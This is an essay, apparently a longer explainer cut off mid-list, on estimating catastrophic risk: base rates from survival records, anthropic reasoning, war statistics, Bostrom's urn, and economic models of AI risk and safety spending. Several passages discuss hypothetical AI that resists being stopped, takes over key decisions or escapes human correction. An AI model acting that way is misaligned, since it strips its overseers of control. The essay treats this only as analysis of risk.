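Muser Press' *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026) reports that the seven planetary boundaries already crossed are all at their worst recorded levels. The other two have improved over the past decade, though airborne particles remain at unsafe levels in some regions. The article also reports that heat stress severe enough to bleach coral affected about 84 percent of the world's reef area between January 2023 and September 2025.

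Crossing a boundary need not cause immediate disaster. The scientists set the limits cautiously, and critics at the Breakthrough Institute, an American think tank that favours technological solutions, argued in 2012 that most of the nine have no known global tipping point. Some of the damage also comes from things that keep people alive. Farmers crossed the nitrogen boundary, for example, by using the fertiliser that now feeds about half of humanity.

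People have nevertheless become healthier and richer while ecosystems have declined. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study published in 2005, looked at 24 benefits that people get from nature, such as crops, pollination and flood protection, and found that 15 were declining. Raudsepp-Hearne, Peterson and colleagues (2010), in *Untangling the Environmentalist's Paradox*, tested four possible explanations:

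| Hypothesis | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People are really becoming worse off, and the usual statistics miss it | Health, literacy and income improved, including in poor and rural countries. Trends in personal security were less clear | Largely rejected |
| Food matters more than nature's other benefits | Food production outpaced population, but the loss of other benefits did serious local harm | Partly supported |
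| Technology has made people less dependent on nature | People used resources more efficiently, but total use kept rising | Partly supported |
| The harm comes after a delay | Some ecosystems collapsed suddenly after long overuse, but nobody knows how long a global delay would be | Partly supported |

The second explanation works well for the world as a whole but less well locally. In Thailand, replacing a small area of mangrove forest with shrimp farms raised the total value people got from the coast, but replacing more lowered it because the forest had also sheltered young fish and protected the shore from floods.

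The third is closest to Simon's view. Natural disasters affected more people and did three times as much economic damage as in 1975, yet killed fewer people, partly because people were richer and better prepared. But carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of output fell by only 1.3 percent a year while the economy grew by 3.2 percent, so total emissions rose. Substitutes also tend to replace one benefit at a time. A review of mangroves, coral reefs and seagrass found that people had replaced only 5 of their 19 benefits with technology such as fish farms and water treatment plants.

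The fourth explanation matters most for anyone extending past trends. Crews had fished for cod off eastern Canada for centuries before new ships and equipment raised the catch to about 800,000 tonnes a year in the late 1960s. The fishery collapsed in the early 1990s, and for years before that, the size of the catch had been a poor guide to how many fish were left. Canada did not reopen the fishery to commercial fishing until 2024, with an initial limit of 18,000 tonnes.

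However, a prediction that harm will come eventually is hard to refute, and welfare has kept rising since 2010, although more slowly. The delay hypothesis would be much stronger if its supporters could say which harms should appear first, and when. Without such predictions, the evidence supports a serious risk of future losses but no date for them.

In the century when people escaped widespread hunger, governments also built nuclear weapons, the first weapons whose use might bring it back within two years. Anyone who cites that century's growth as evidence about technology should count those weapons too.

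## What a record of survival can show about future risk

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years without destroying itself. Optimists can reasonably count this as evidence that people can manage a dangerous technology, but 81 years is a short time, and we would probably have seen the same record whether the risk was very low or fairly high.

### Russell's chicken

The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the best-known warning against trusting an unbroken record. In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), he described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then kills it. He used the example to show that a pattern can hold every time it has been observed and still fail the next time.

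By the morning it was killed, the chicken had more evidence than ever that the man would keep feeding it. But it did not know that he was fattening it to eat, which was why he both fed it and killed it. A pet cat can have the same record of daily meals and die of old age. Someone who knew why each owner fed the animal could easily predict which one would be killed, but someone who had only counted the meals could not.

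The story does not prove that past experience is worthless. Russell went on to defend induction (reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones) by appealing to a general principle, which *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction* examines. He also pointed out that a probable expectation can still turn out wrong, as the chicken's did after being right every previous day.

David Hume raised a deeper problem in the eighteenth century. We expect the future to resemble the past because it has before, but that reasoning assumes what it is supposed to prove. Many philosophers have accepted that nobody can solve this problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*. But Hume's problem applies to every forecast, including one that AI will cause a disaster, so it doesn't help either side.

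### Eighty-one years without a catastrophe

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a limited record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

No civilisation-ending event has happened in the 81 years since 1945, so s is 0 and n is 81. The rule gives a hazard rate of 1/83, which means a chance of about 1.2 percent that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet.

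Laplace assumed that every hazard rate between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely before we look at the record. Each quiet year then makes the higher rates less likely. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row is (1 − h)^81. Averaging all the possible rates, weighted by that chance, gives 1/83.

Under the same assumption, the chance of surviving another m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 100 years that is 82/182, or 45 percent, so the chance of a civilisation-ending event is 55 percent. Compounding a fixed annual risk of 1/83 over the century would put that chance at 70 percent. The correct figure is lower because we do not know the true rate, and each further year without such an event would lower our estimate of it.

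We can also ask which rates the record makes implausible, without assuming anything about which were likely beforehand. Setting (1 − h)^81 equal to 0.05 gives h = 3.6 percent. At any higher constant rate, a run of 81 quiet years would happen less than one time in twenty. Lower rates are much harder to tell apart:

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one event in the next 100 years |
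|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 39% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |

Yearly catastrophe risks of 0.01 percent and 0.5 percent imply very different risks over the next century, but surviving the past 81 years would be unsurprising under either.

None of these figures is an estimate of the actual risk. The 55 percent depends heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which is hard to believe. In 1945 it would have implied a 50 percent chance that civilisation would end within a year, and a 99 percent chance that it would end within a century. Someone who was instead as confident in 1945 as if they had already seen 1,000 years without a catastrophe would have put the risk over the next 100 years at 9.1 percent. After 81 years of survival, they would have lowered their estimate for the next 100 years only to 8.5 percent.

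The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, while genetic engineering did not exist in 1945. Apart from the fact that civilisation survived, the calculation leaves out everything we know about those years, including the close calls. A better estimate would use that information, but would then depend on judgements about causes as well as a count of years.

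### The much longer record of natural hazards

Humanity has a far longer record of surviving asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to work out how high the natural risk could be. If the rate of extinction is μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of a species lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, reduces the 1 in 87,000 figure to 1 in 870,000.

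Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked these limits against other evidence. By the highest estimate they cite, a typical mammal species has about a 1 in 550,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. One study suggests that volcanic eruptions of over 1,000 cubic kilometres happen much more often than such extinctions, about once every 17,000 years. If so, humanity has lived through roughly a dozen of them, and most cannot come close to causing extinction.

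This result is much stronger than any we can get from 81 years, because the record is about 2,500 times as long. It also covers natural dangers that nobody has identified yet, but it applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller over human history. Our ancestors survived volcanoes for 200,000 years, which gives us reason to think we can too, but their survival is not evidence about nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, which they never faced.

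Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human activity probably poses a greater extinction risk than natural causes do. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the highest natural rate consistent with the record. The comparison is rough because Kennedy may have been too pessimistic and 1962 was an unusually dangerous year.

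The long record is also evidence about extinction rather than the collapse of civilisation, because for most of those 200,000 years nobody had farms or cities.

### The anthropic shadow

Nobody can look back on a past in which everyone died, so a record of survival may be distorted. This kind of distortion is called an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that it makes people underestimate the risk of the worst natural disasters.

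In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in each million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth over a million years:

1. On 500 planets there is no eruption, and people survive on all of them.
2. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them.
3. Of the 550 planets that still have people, 50 have had an eruption, which is 1 in 11.

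The survivors see eruptions on 9 percent of their planets, but the real chance of an eruption was 50 percent. The deadlier the eruptions, the larger the gap. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that if an event would certainly kill everyone, its absence from the historical record should give us no confidence that it is rare. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had made a similar argument about cosmic disasters that could destroy the Earth.

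The arithmetic is correct, but Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. Ćirković and colleagues look only at planets where people survived and ask how many eruptions those planets have had. Thomas points out that surviving for a long time is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

Suppose a planet's inhabitants have survived for 11 million years and found traces of one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each million years is 50 percent or 1 in 11. As before, each eruption has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone.

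| | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 1 in 11 | Which the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive for 11 million years | 0.14% | 39% | The lower chance, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | The higher chance, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | The lower chance, by 72 to 1 |

The selection effect appears in the middle row, where a low count of eruptions favours the more dangerous hypothesis, but the top row outweighs it. The combined result of 72 to 1 is the same as the inhabitants would get from counting eruptions if eruptions were harmless. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, had also argued that the effect should make no difference.

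Thomas makes the same point with a Martian called Jill, who studies Earth's history to estimate how common eruptions are. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so no selection effect can distort her estimate. A human called Jack has the same evidence about Earth, so he should reach the same estimate, even though he could not have observed an eruption that wiped out humanity.

Thomas's argument is convincing for ordinary reasoning about chances, but it depends on a disputed assumption. Some philosophers think that when a disaster changes how many people ever live, learning which of those people you are can be evidence about how likely the disaster was. Thomas thinks such puzzles should not overturn ordinary reasoning about known chances, but acknowledges that others will disagree.

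The dispute makes little difference to estimates of the natural extinction rate. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed for a selection effect in their simplest model, their upper limits less than doubled even in the worst case. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would usually have done so quickly, so our long history is evidence against such a high rate. The model fails if intelligent observers must always take about 200,000 years to develop science, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible. On Thomas's view, the limits need no correction for selection.

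The anthropic shadow also has little bearing on the nuclear record. Even the largest nuclear war climate scientists have modelled would probably leave more than a billion people alive, and they would know it had happened. So the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is real evidence, and its main weakness is that 81 years is a short time.

### Wars and heavy tails

A past average can also mislead when the quantity is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so measuring a few hundred people gives a good estimate of the average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that heights followed the same kind of distribution as war deaths. If Americans still averaged 1.7 metres, 180 million of them would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone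 who measured a few hundred of them would probably get the average badly wrong.

Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among those with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, his fitted curve implies that a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold range of war sizes therefore accounts for about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it, so most expected deaths come from the largest wars, which are very rare.

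*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) examined 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. The distribution of death tolls had such a heavy tail that it implied an infinite average. Because a war cannot kill more people than exist, Cirillo and Taleb adjusted the distribution to stop at the world's population, then 7.2 billion.

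They then compared the recorded average with the average that the adjusted curve implies, which they call the "shadow mean". For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. If the curve is right, the recorded average understates the expected deaths per conflict by about half. But the higher figure assumes that the curve keeps its shape for wars far larger than any that have happened, which nobody can check.

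Cirillo and Taleb calculated that conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, with huge variation. If such wars start at random at that rate, about half the gaps between them will last 60 years or more. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the decades since the Second World War cannot show that the danger has fallen, although they also found no evidence that it has stayed the same.

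This conflicts with a common reading of Pinker, who wrote about the "long peace" among great powers and rich countries since 1945. Taleb had attacked the idea in an earlier essay, and Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He pointed out that he repeatedly denies in his book that a catastrophic war is impossible. Pinker thinks that if major wars have become less likely but the worst possible war has become more destructive, it is meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall.

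Pinker also had evidence besides the number of quiet years. Rich countries conscript fewer people and spend a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and their leaders no longer discuss invading each other. If the long peace were only luck, France and Germany would be as likely to fight now as they were in 1910, which is hard to believe. This is a good reply because it concerns the causes of war, whereas the chicken could not observe the causes of its own survival. It is much less informative about the risk of war between nuclear powers that still regard each other as enemies.

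Statisticians have tested for a change and reached different answers:

- **Clauset found that the long peace could be chance.** Large wars began about every 6 years before 1940 and about every 13 years from then until 2003. In simulations where the danger never changes, a period at least that peaceful turns up 62 percent of the time. The pattern would have to last about another century to become statistically convincing. If the danger is constant, there is a 43 percent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.
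- **Another team did find changes.** Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for dates at which the pattern of deaths shifted, without choosing any date in advance. They found shifts around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and also in the 1830s and in 1994.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Large wars are so rare that Clauset's test could easily miss a real improvement, and Clauset says only that any change cannot have been dramatic. Fagan and colleagues show that something changed, but a period with fewer deaths can still end. In 1858, 56 years before the First World War began, the historian Henry Buckle wrote that the decline of war "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history" (quoted by Cirillo in *Forecasting*, 2020).

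Recent years have been worse. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. There were 65 armed conflicts in total, and Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) gives a death toll of 244,600, up from 187,000 in 2024. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) puts the toll at more than 255,000, using data from the same programme. These figures are evidence against a steady decline in conflict, but the Second World War killed about fifty times as many people per year. Neither a few bad years nor a few quiet decades show much about the chance of another war on that scale.

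### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom's 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", deals with inventions that nobody has made yet and that, unlike war, have no history to study. Its image of a black ball in an urn of inventions illustrates the hypothesis that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people change how they govern themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

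The claim depends on three features of the present world. Governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries cannot reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate. People have such varied motives that at least a few would cause mass destruction if they could. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

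Bostrom describes several ways in which an invention could be a black ball:

- **It makes mass destruction easy.** Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories. Physicists did not know in advance that this would be so, and Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.
- **It rewards attacking first.** If a country could destroy its rivals' weapons without suffering retaliation, its leaders might strike out of fear that a rival would do so.
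- **It rewards many small harms.** Millions of people could each gain a little from something that is disastrous in total, as with a much worse version of global warming.
- **It has a hidden danger.** In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not react.

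The urn raises the same statistical problem as the quiet years. Suppose the first 1,000 balls drawn include no black ones. By Laplace's rule, the chance that the next ball is black is only 1 in 1,002, but the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 is 50 percent. A long run without a catastrophic invention is therefore good evidence that the next invention will be safe, but weak evidence that all future ones will be. As before, these probabilities depend on what we assumed at the start. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

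Critics object that inventions are not random draws, because people choose what to research and can avoid some dangers, as most governments did when they agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, so the example also supports Bostrom. New defences can also make an old invention less dangerous, which is part of Deutsch's reply. Bostrom partly agrees and recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

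A further objection is that no number of safe inventions could refute the hypothesis, because a black ball might always come later. This is a fair criticism of the general claim, but not of claims about a particular technology, since scientists can investigate how hard a given weapon would be to build and how well people could defend against it.

Many readers object most to Bostrom's remedy. If anyone could easily cause mass destruction, the only way to prevent it might be to watch everyone all the time, and Bostrom describes what such surveillance would involve. A government with that power could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom acknowledges this danger, which is a strong reason to resist the remedy but does not make the hypothesis less likely to be true.

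### Which past cases to count

Every calculation from a record depends on the choice of reference class. Changing the starting date alone can change the answer enormously. These figures all apply Laplace's rule to the chance of a catastrophe in the next 100 years:

| Record | Quiet years so far | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 0.05% |
| Since Watt's steam engine patent | 257 | 28% |
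| Since the first nuclear weapons | 81 | 55% |
| Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 | 4 | 95% |

All four records are accurate, and the rule gives no basis for choosing among them. Forecasters who start from base rates also have to choose which record to use.

Optimists usually group AI with other new technologies, none of which has destroyed civilisation so far. They do this because people design, sell and regulate AI much as they do other products, and can fix many of its faults as they appear.

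Pessimists place AI in a different class, the arrival of a more capable agent, because an AI system may be able to make plans, acquire resources and respond to attempts to stop it. One possible example of such an arrival is the spread of *Homo sapiens* out of Africa. Several other human species, including the Neanderthals, were alive at the time, and all have since died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage probably drove some of them to extinction.

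The Neanderthal comparison has serious weaknesses. Scientists still debate how much climate change and small, inbred populations contributed to the Neanderthals' extinction. Neanderthals also competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and land, and they had no part in shaping their rivals. AI developers, by contrast, choose how to train their systems, and can test them before release and shut them down afterwards.

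States and large companies offer a more encouraging comparison, because humanity has survived them and often benefited from them, even though they can act and plan on a scale no individual can match and have killed millions of people. But they consist of people, who can refuse orders, and they depend on workers, taxpayers or customers, all of whom an AI system might eventually do without.

The choice of comparison should depend on what caused the outcome in the earlier cases. Steam and electricity stayed under human control because they could not act by themselves, so they are a good guide to AI systems that work as tools but not to systems that pursue goals. The extinction of the Neanderthals is relevant only if AI systems would compete with people for resources and people could not correct the systems.

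Someone who is unsure can divide their confidence between the classes. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that AI resembles earlier technologies, with a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, and a 10 percent chance that it resembles a more capable rival, with a 20 percent risk. The total risk is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, or about 2 percent

Almost all of that risk comes from the class that optimists consider unlikely. Making ordinary technology even safer would hardly change the total, so optimists have to show that AI does not belong in the second class. They can rightly reply that anyone can invent a frightening comparison and give it a 10 percent chance. The 10 percent estimate therefore needs support from evidence about AI systems themselves, such as whether they pursue goals nobody gave them and whether they accept correction.

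## Economic models of growth and catastrophic risk

A civilisation that faces a constant 1-in-200 risk of destruction each year will eventually be destroyed, however rich it gets. Optimists can reply that the risk may fall as people get richer, because they can afford more precautions. Several economists have tested this argument with models in which technology raises income but may also cause extinction, a possibility that standard growth models leave out.

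### Risk that rises and then falls

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that stopping technological progress is safe only if present technology is safe. Otherwise, the present yearly risk would continue indefinitely. If more advanced technology would eventually bring the risk close to zero, developing it sooner would mean fewer dangerous years.

To explain why advanced technology might be safer, they add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everyone. Technology makes it possible to consume an amount A. The planner lets people consume a share x of it and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by monitoring for new diseases or banning a profitable but dangerous process:

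consumption = A × x

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here α is how strongly new technology raises the risk, β is how strongly giving up consumption lowers it, and δ̄ sets the overall level of risk. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles, people can halve the hazard rate by keeping their consumption the same, because x then halves and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2.

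Whether the planner wants to do this depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so welfare has a ceiling. People near the ceiling gain little from more consumption but would still lose everything in a catastrophe, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety.

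At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the risk rises with technology. Later, safety spending grows fast enough to bring the risk down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists draw for pollution.

In their simulation, technology improves by 2 percent a year and γ is 1.5. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent now, peaks in about 25 years, and eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year. Civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

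This is the best theoretical support for optimism based on growth, because it explains why danger could fall as people get richer, even if the planner cares little about distant generations. But the same simulation includes a 35 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, so it hardly supports the claim that technology will not cause one.

### When growth does not make people safer

In this model, civilisation can survive indefinitely only if β is greater than α and γ is greater than 1. If β is no greater than α, safety spending cannot keep up with the new dangers unless people become steadily poorer. If γ is 1 or less, welfare has no ceiling, and the planner never brings the risk down fast enough to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

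Economists who estimate γ from how people save and work mostly get values above 1, though people may not feel about extinction as they do about saving. There is much less evidence that β exceeds α. In an early version of the paper, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive. Research productivity has fallen in most fields economists have measured.

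The weakest assumption is that governments will respond as the planner does. If people in the simulation never gave up consumption for safety, the hazard rate would keep rising by 2 percent a year, and the chance of a catastrophe within 200 years would be 93 percent. Civilisation would have an even chance of lasting about 135 years, compared with about 690 years if technology stopped advancing now.

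Real governments do not behave like the planner. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. Rivalry can also outweigh the effect of wealth. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries may build dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, however much their people consume. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model competing AI developers instead of a single planner. In their model, giving each firm more resources always makes advanced AI arrive sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

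The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology can speed up but safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. With one set of numbers, civilisation has a 14 percent chance of surviving if the dangerous technology develops slowly and no chance if it develops quickly. The model would therefore fit faster AI progress poorly if that progress sped up weapons research more than defences. This matters for commentary such as *AI acceleration*, a newsletter post that uses the model to suggest that faster AI may be safer.

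Risk may also come from developing a technology rather than having it, as with a laboratory experiment that could go wrong. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, running them sooner doesn't change the total risk, and never running them is safest. But if running many at once makes each one more dangerous, running them faster can increase the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

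Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, though some readers have taken their work as an argument against caution. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026), for example, concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, growth makes people safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

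### How much risk faster growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long people should use an AI that makes them richer but might kill everyone. Using it for another year raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a chance δ of extinction. It is worth continuing as long as:

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000.

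Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the loss is equivalent to 1% × 6 = 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the gain, so people should use AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the loss rises to 12 percent, which is more than the gain, so they should stop using it immediately.

Even at a risk of 1 percent they should stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer. The two sides balance when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ:

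| γ | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With γ at 1, v rises by only 1 each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7, so raising v from 6 to 10 requires consumption to grow more than 50-fold. With γ at 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and a 57 percent increase is enough. The difference between a 33 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction therefore comes entirely from an assumption about how much people value becoming very rich.

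The model's weakest assumption is that the yearly risk is fixed. Jones acknowledges that developers might learn to make the AI safer, in which case it could be better to wait. The risk could also rise as the AI becomes more capable.

### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, either everyone dies at once or consumption grows by 10 percent a year. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks worth taking:

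| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, welfare has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption would raise the 4.9 percent only to 7.1 percent. Longer lives make a much bigger difference because they add years of welfare rather than more consumption in each year.

A simplified calculation gives most of the effect. Jones discounts future welfare by 1 percent a year, on top of the 1 percent death rate, so a steady stream of welfare is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly value. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015 ≈ 66.7 times. People would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7 = 25 percent in exchange for longer lives, even if they got no richer.

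Giving more weight to the future can make the gamble even more attractive. When Jones lowers the discount rate in the version with infinite consumption and longer lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent. This is partly because births continue at the same rate, so longer lives also make the population grow permanently faster.

These results depend on treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The results also assume that people can gain the longer lives only by accepting the risk from AI. If ordinary medical research would halve the death rate fifty years later, AI would add much less, and waiting would be more attractive.

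### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If people are going to develop AI anyway, the practical decision is how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

American government agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. But safety spending might not work, so Jones multiplies three quantities:

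s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that people should spend on reducing the risk. Jones suggests three cautious figures: 1 percent more spending reduces the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, the risk is 1 percent, and a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. These give s = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of income.

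The full model gives spending of 15.8 percent of output a year for ten years. It assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. Ten years of this spending lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

Because these figures are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of output, without counting any benefit to future generations. In 33 percent of the simulations, though, the best amount was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. The weakest assumption is how effective safety spending would be, since nobody has tried it on anything like this scale.

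### The economics of p(doom)

"P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar disaster. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they first released in 2025, break it into four probabilities:

- **p₁** is the chance that people develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than they can.
- **p₂** is the chance that such AI takes over the most important decisions.
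- **p₃** is the chance that its goals then conflict with human welfare from the start.
- **p₄** is the chance that its goals are good at first but nobody can correct them when that changes.

Each later probability assumes that the earlier steps have led to that point. There are two routes to disaster, so:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the chance of disaster is 12.5 + 6.25 = 18.75 percent. There is a 50 percent chance that nobody builds such AI, a 25 percent chance that people build it and stay in control, and a 6.25 percent chance of "cornucopia", in which the AI takes over and serves people well.

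An AI could cause disaster without being hostile. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water. It might let side effects of rapid growth build up until they become deadly. It might also stop working after people have forgotten how to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with cornucopia, in which growth is perhaps 30 percent a year. In their preferred case, where γ is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, the planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction in exchange for cornucopia. The limit is 45 percent if γ is 1 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

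The limit of 0.28 percent is much lower than Jones's models suggest, mainly because Growiec and Prettner use a far higher value of life. They measure consumption relative to the level at which life is no better than death, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. In their preferred case, this makes a year of life worth roughly 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones values it at six. With Jones's figure, the same calculation gives a limit of about 16 percent.

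Their conclusion that people spend far too little on AI safety depends less on this choice. With γ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. These sacrifices are less extreme than they look, because at 30 percent growth people would return to their original consumption in about seven years. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

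However, 87.5 percent is the most that people would pay for complete safety. Jones's figures are lower because they are for spending on research that might fail. Growiec and Prettner also assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over, because human decisions would slow it down. If people could get most of the growth while staying in control, they would have little reason to risk letting AI take over.

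### Where the risk figures come from

Economists can use these models to work out under what conditions growth would make people safer, but not to estimate the size of the risk, which they have to assume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their starting risk of 0.1 percent a year to match a figure from a 2007 review of climate economics. Jones describes the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent in *The A.I. Dilemma* as "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner chose their four probabilities to reproduce well-known people's guesses.

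In Jones's first model, AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year is worth using at today's living standards only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7 percent (10/6). Two people with the same values would reach opposite conclusions if one put the risk at 1 percent and the other at 2 percent. They could not easily settle their disagreement by looking at past experience, because a period without catastrophe as long as the one since 1945 would not be surprising at either rate.

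## How AI so far compares with earlier technologies

Observations of AI systems can show whether AI shares the features that helped societies absorb steam, electricity and earlier computing. Five of them mattered most:

- **Slow spread.** Factories took decades to adopt electric motors, so workers, firms and lawmakers had time to adjust.
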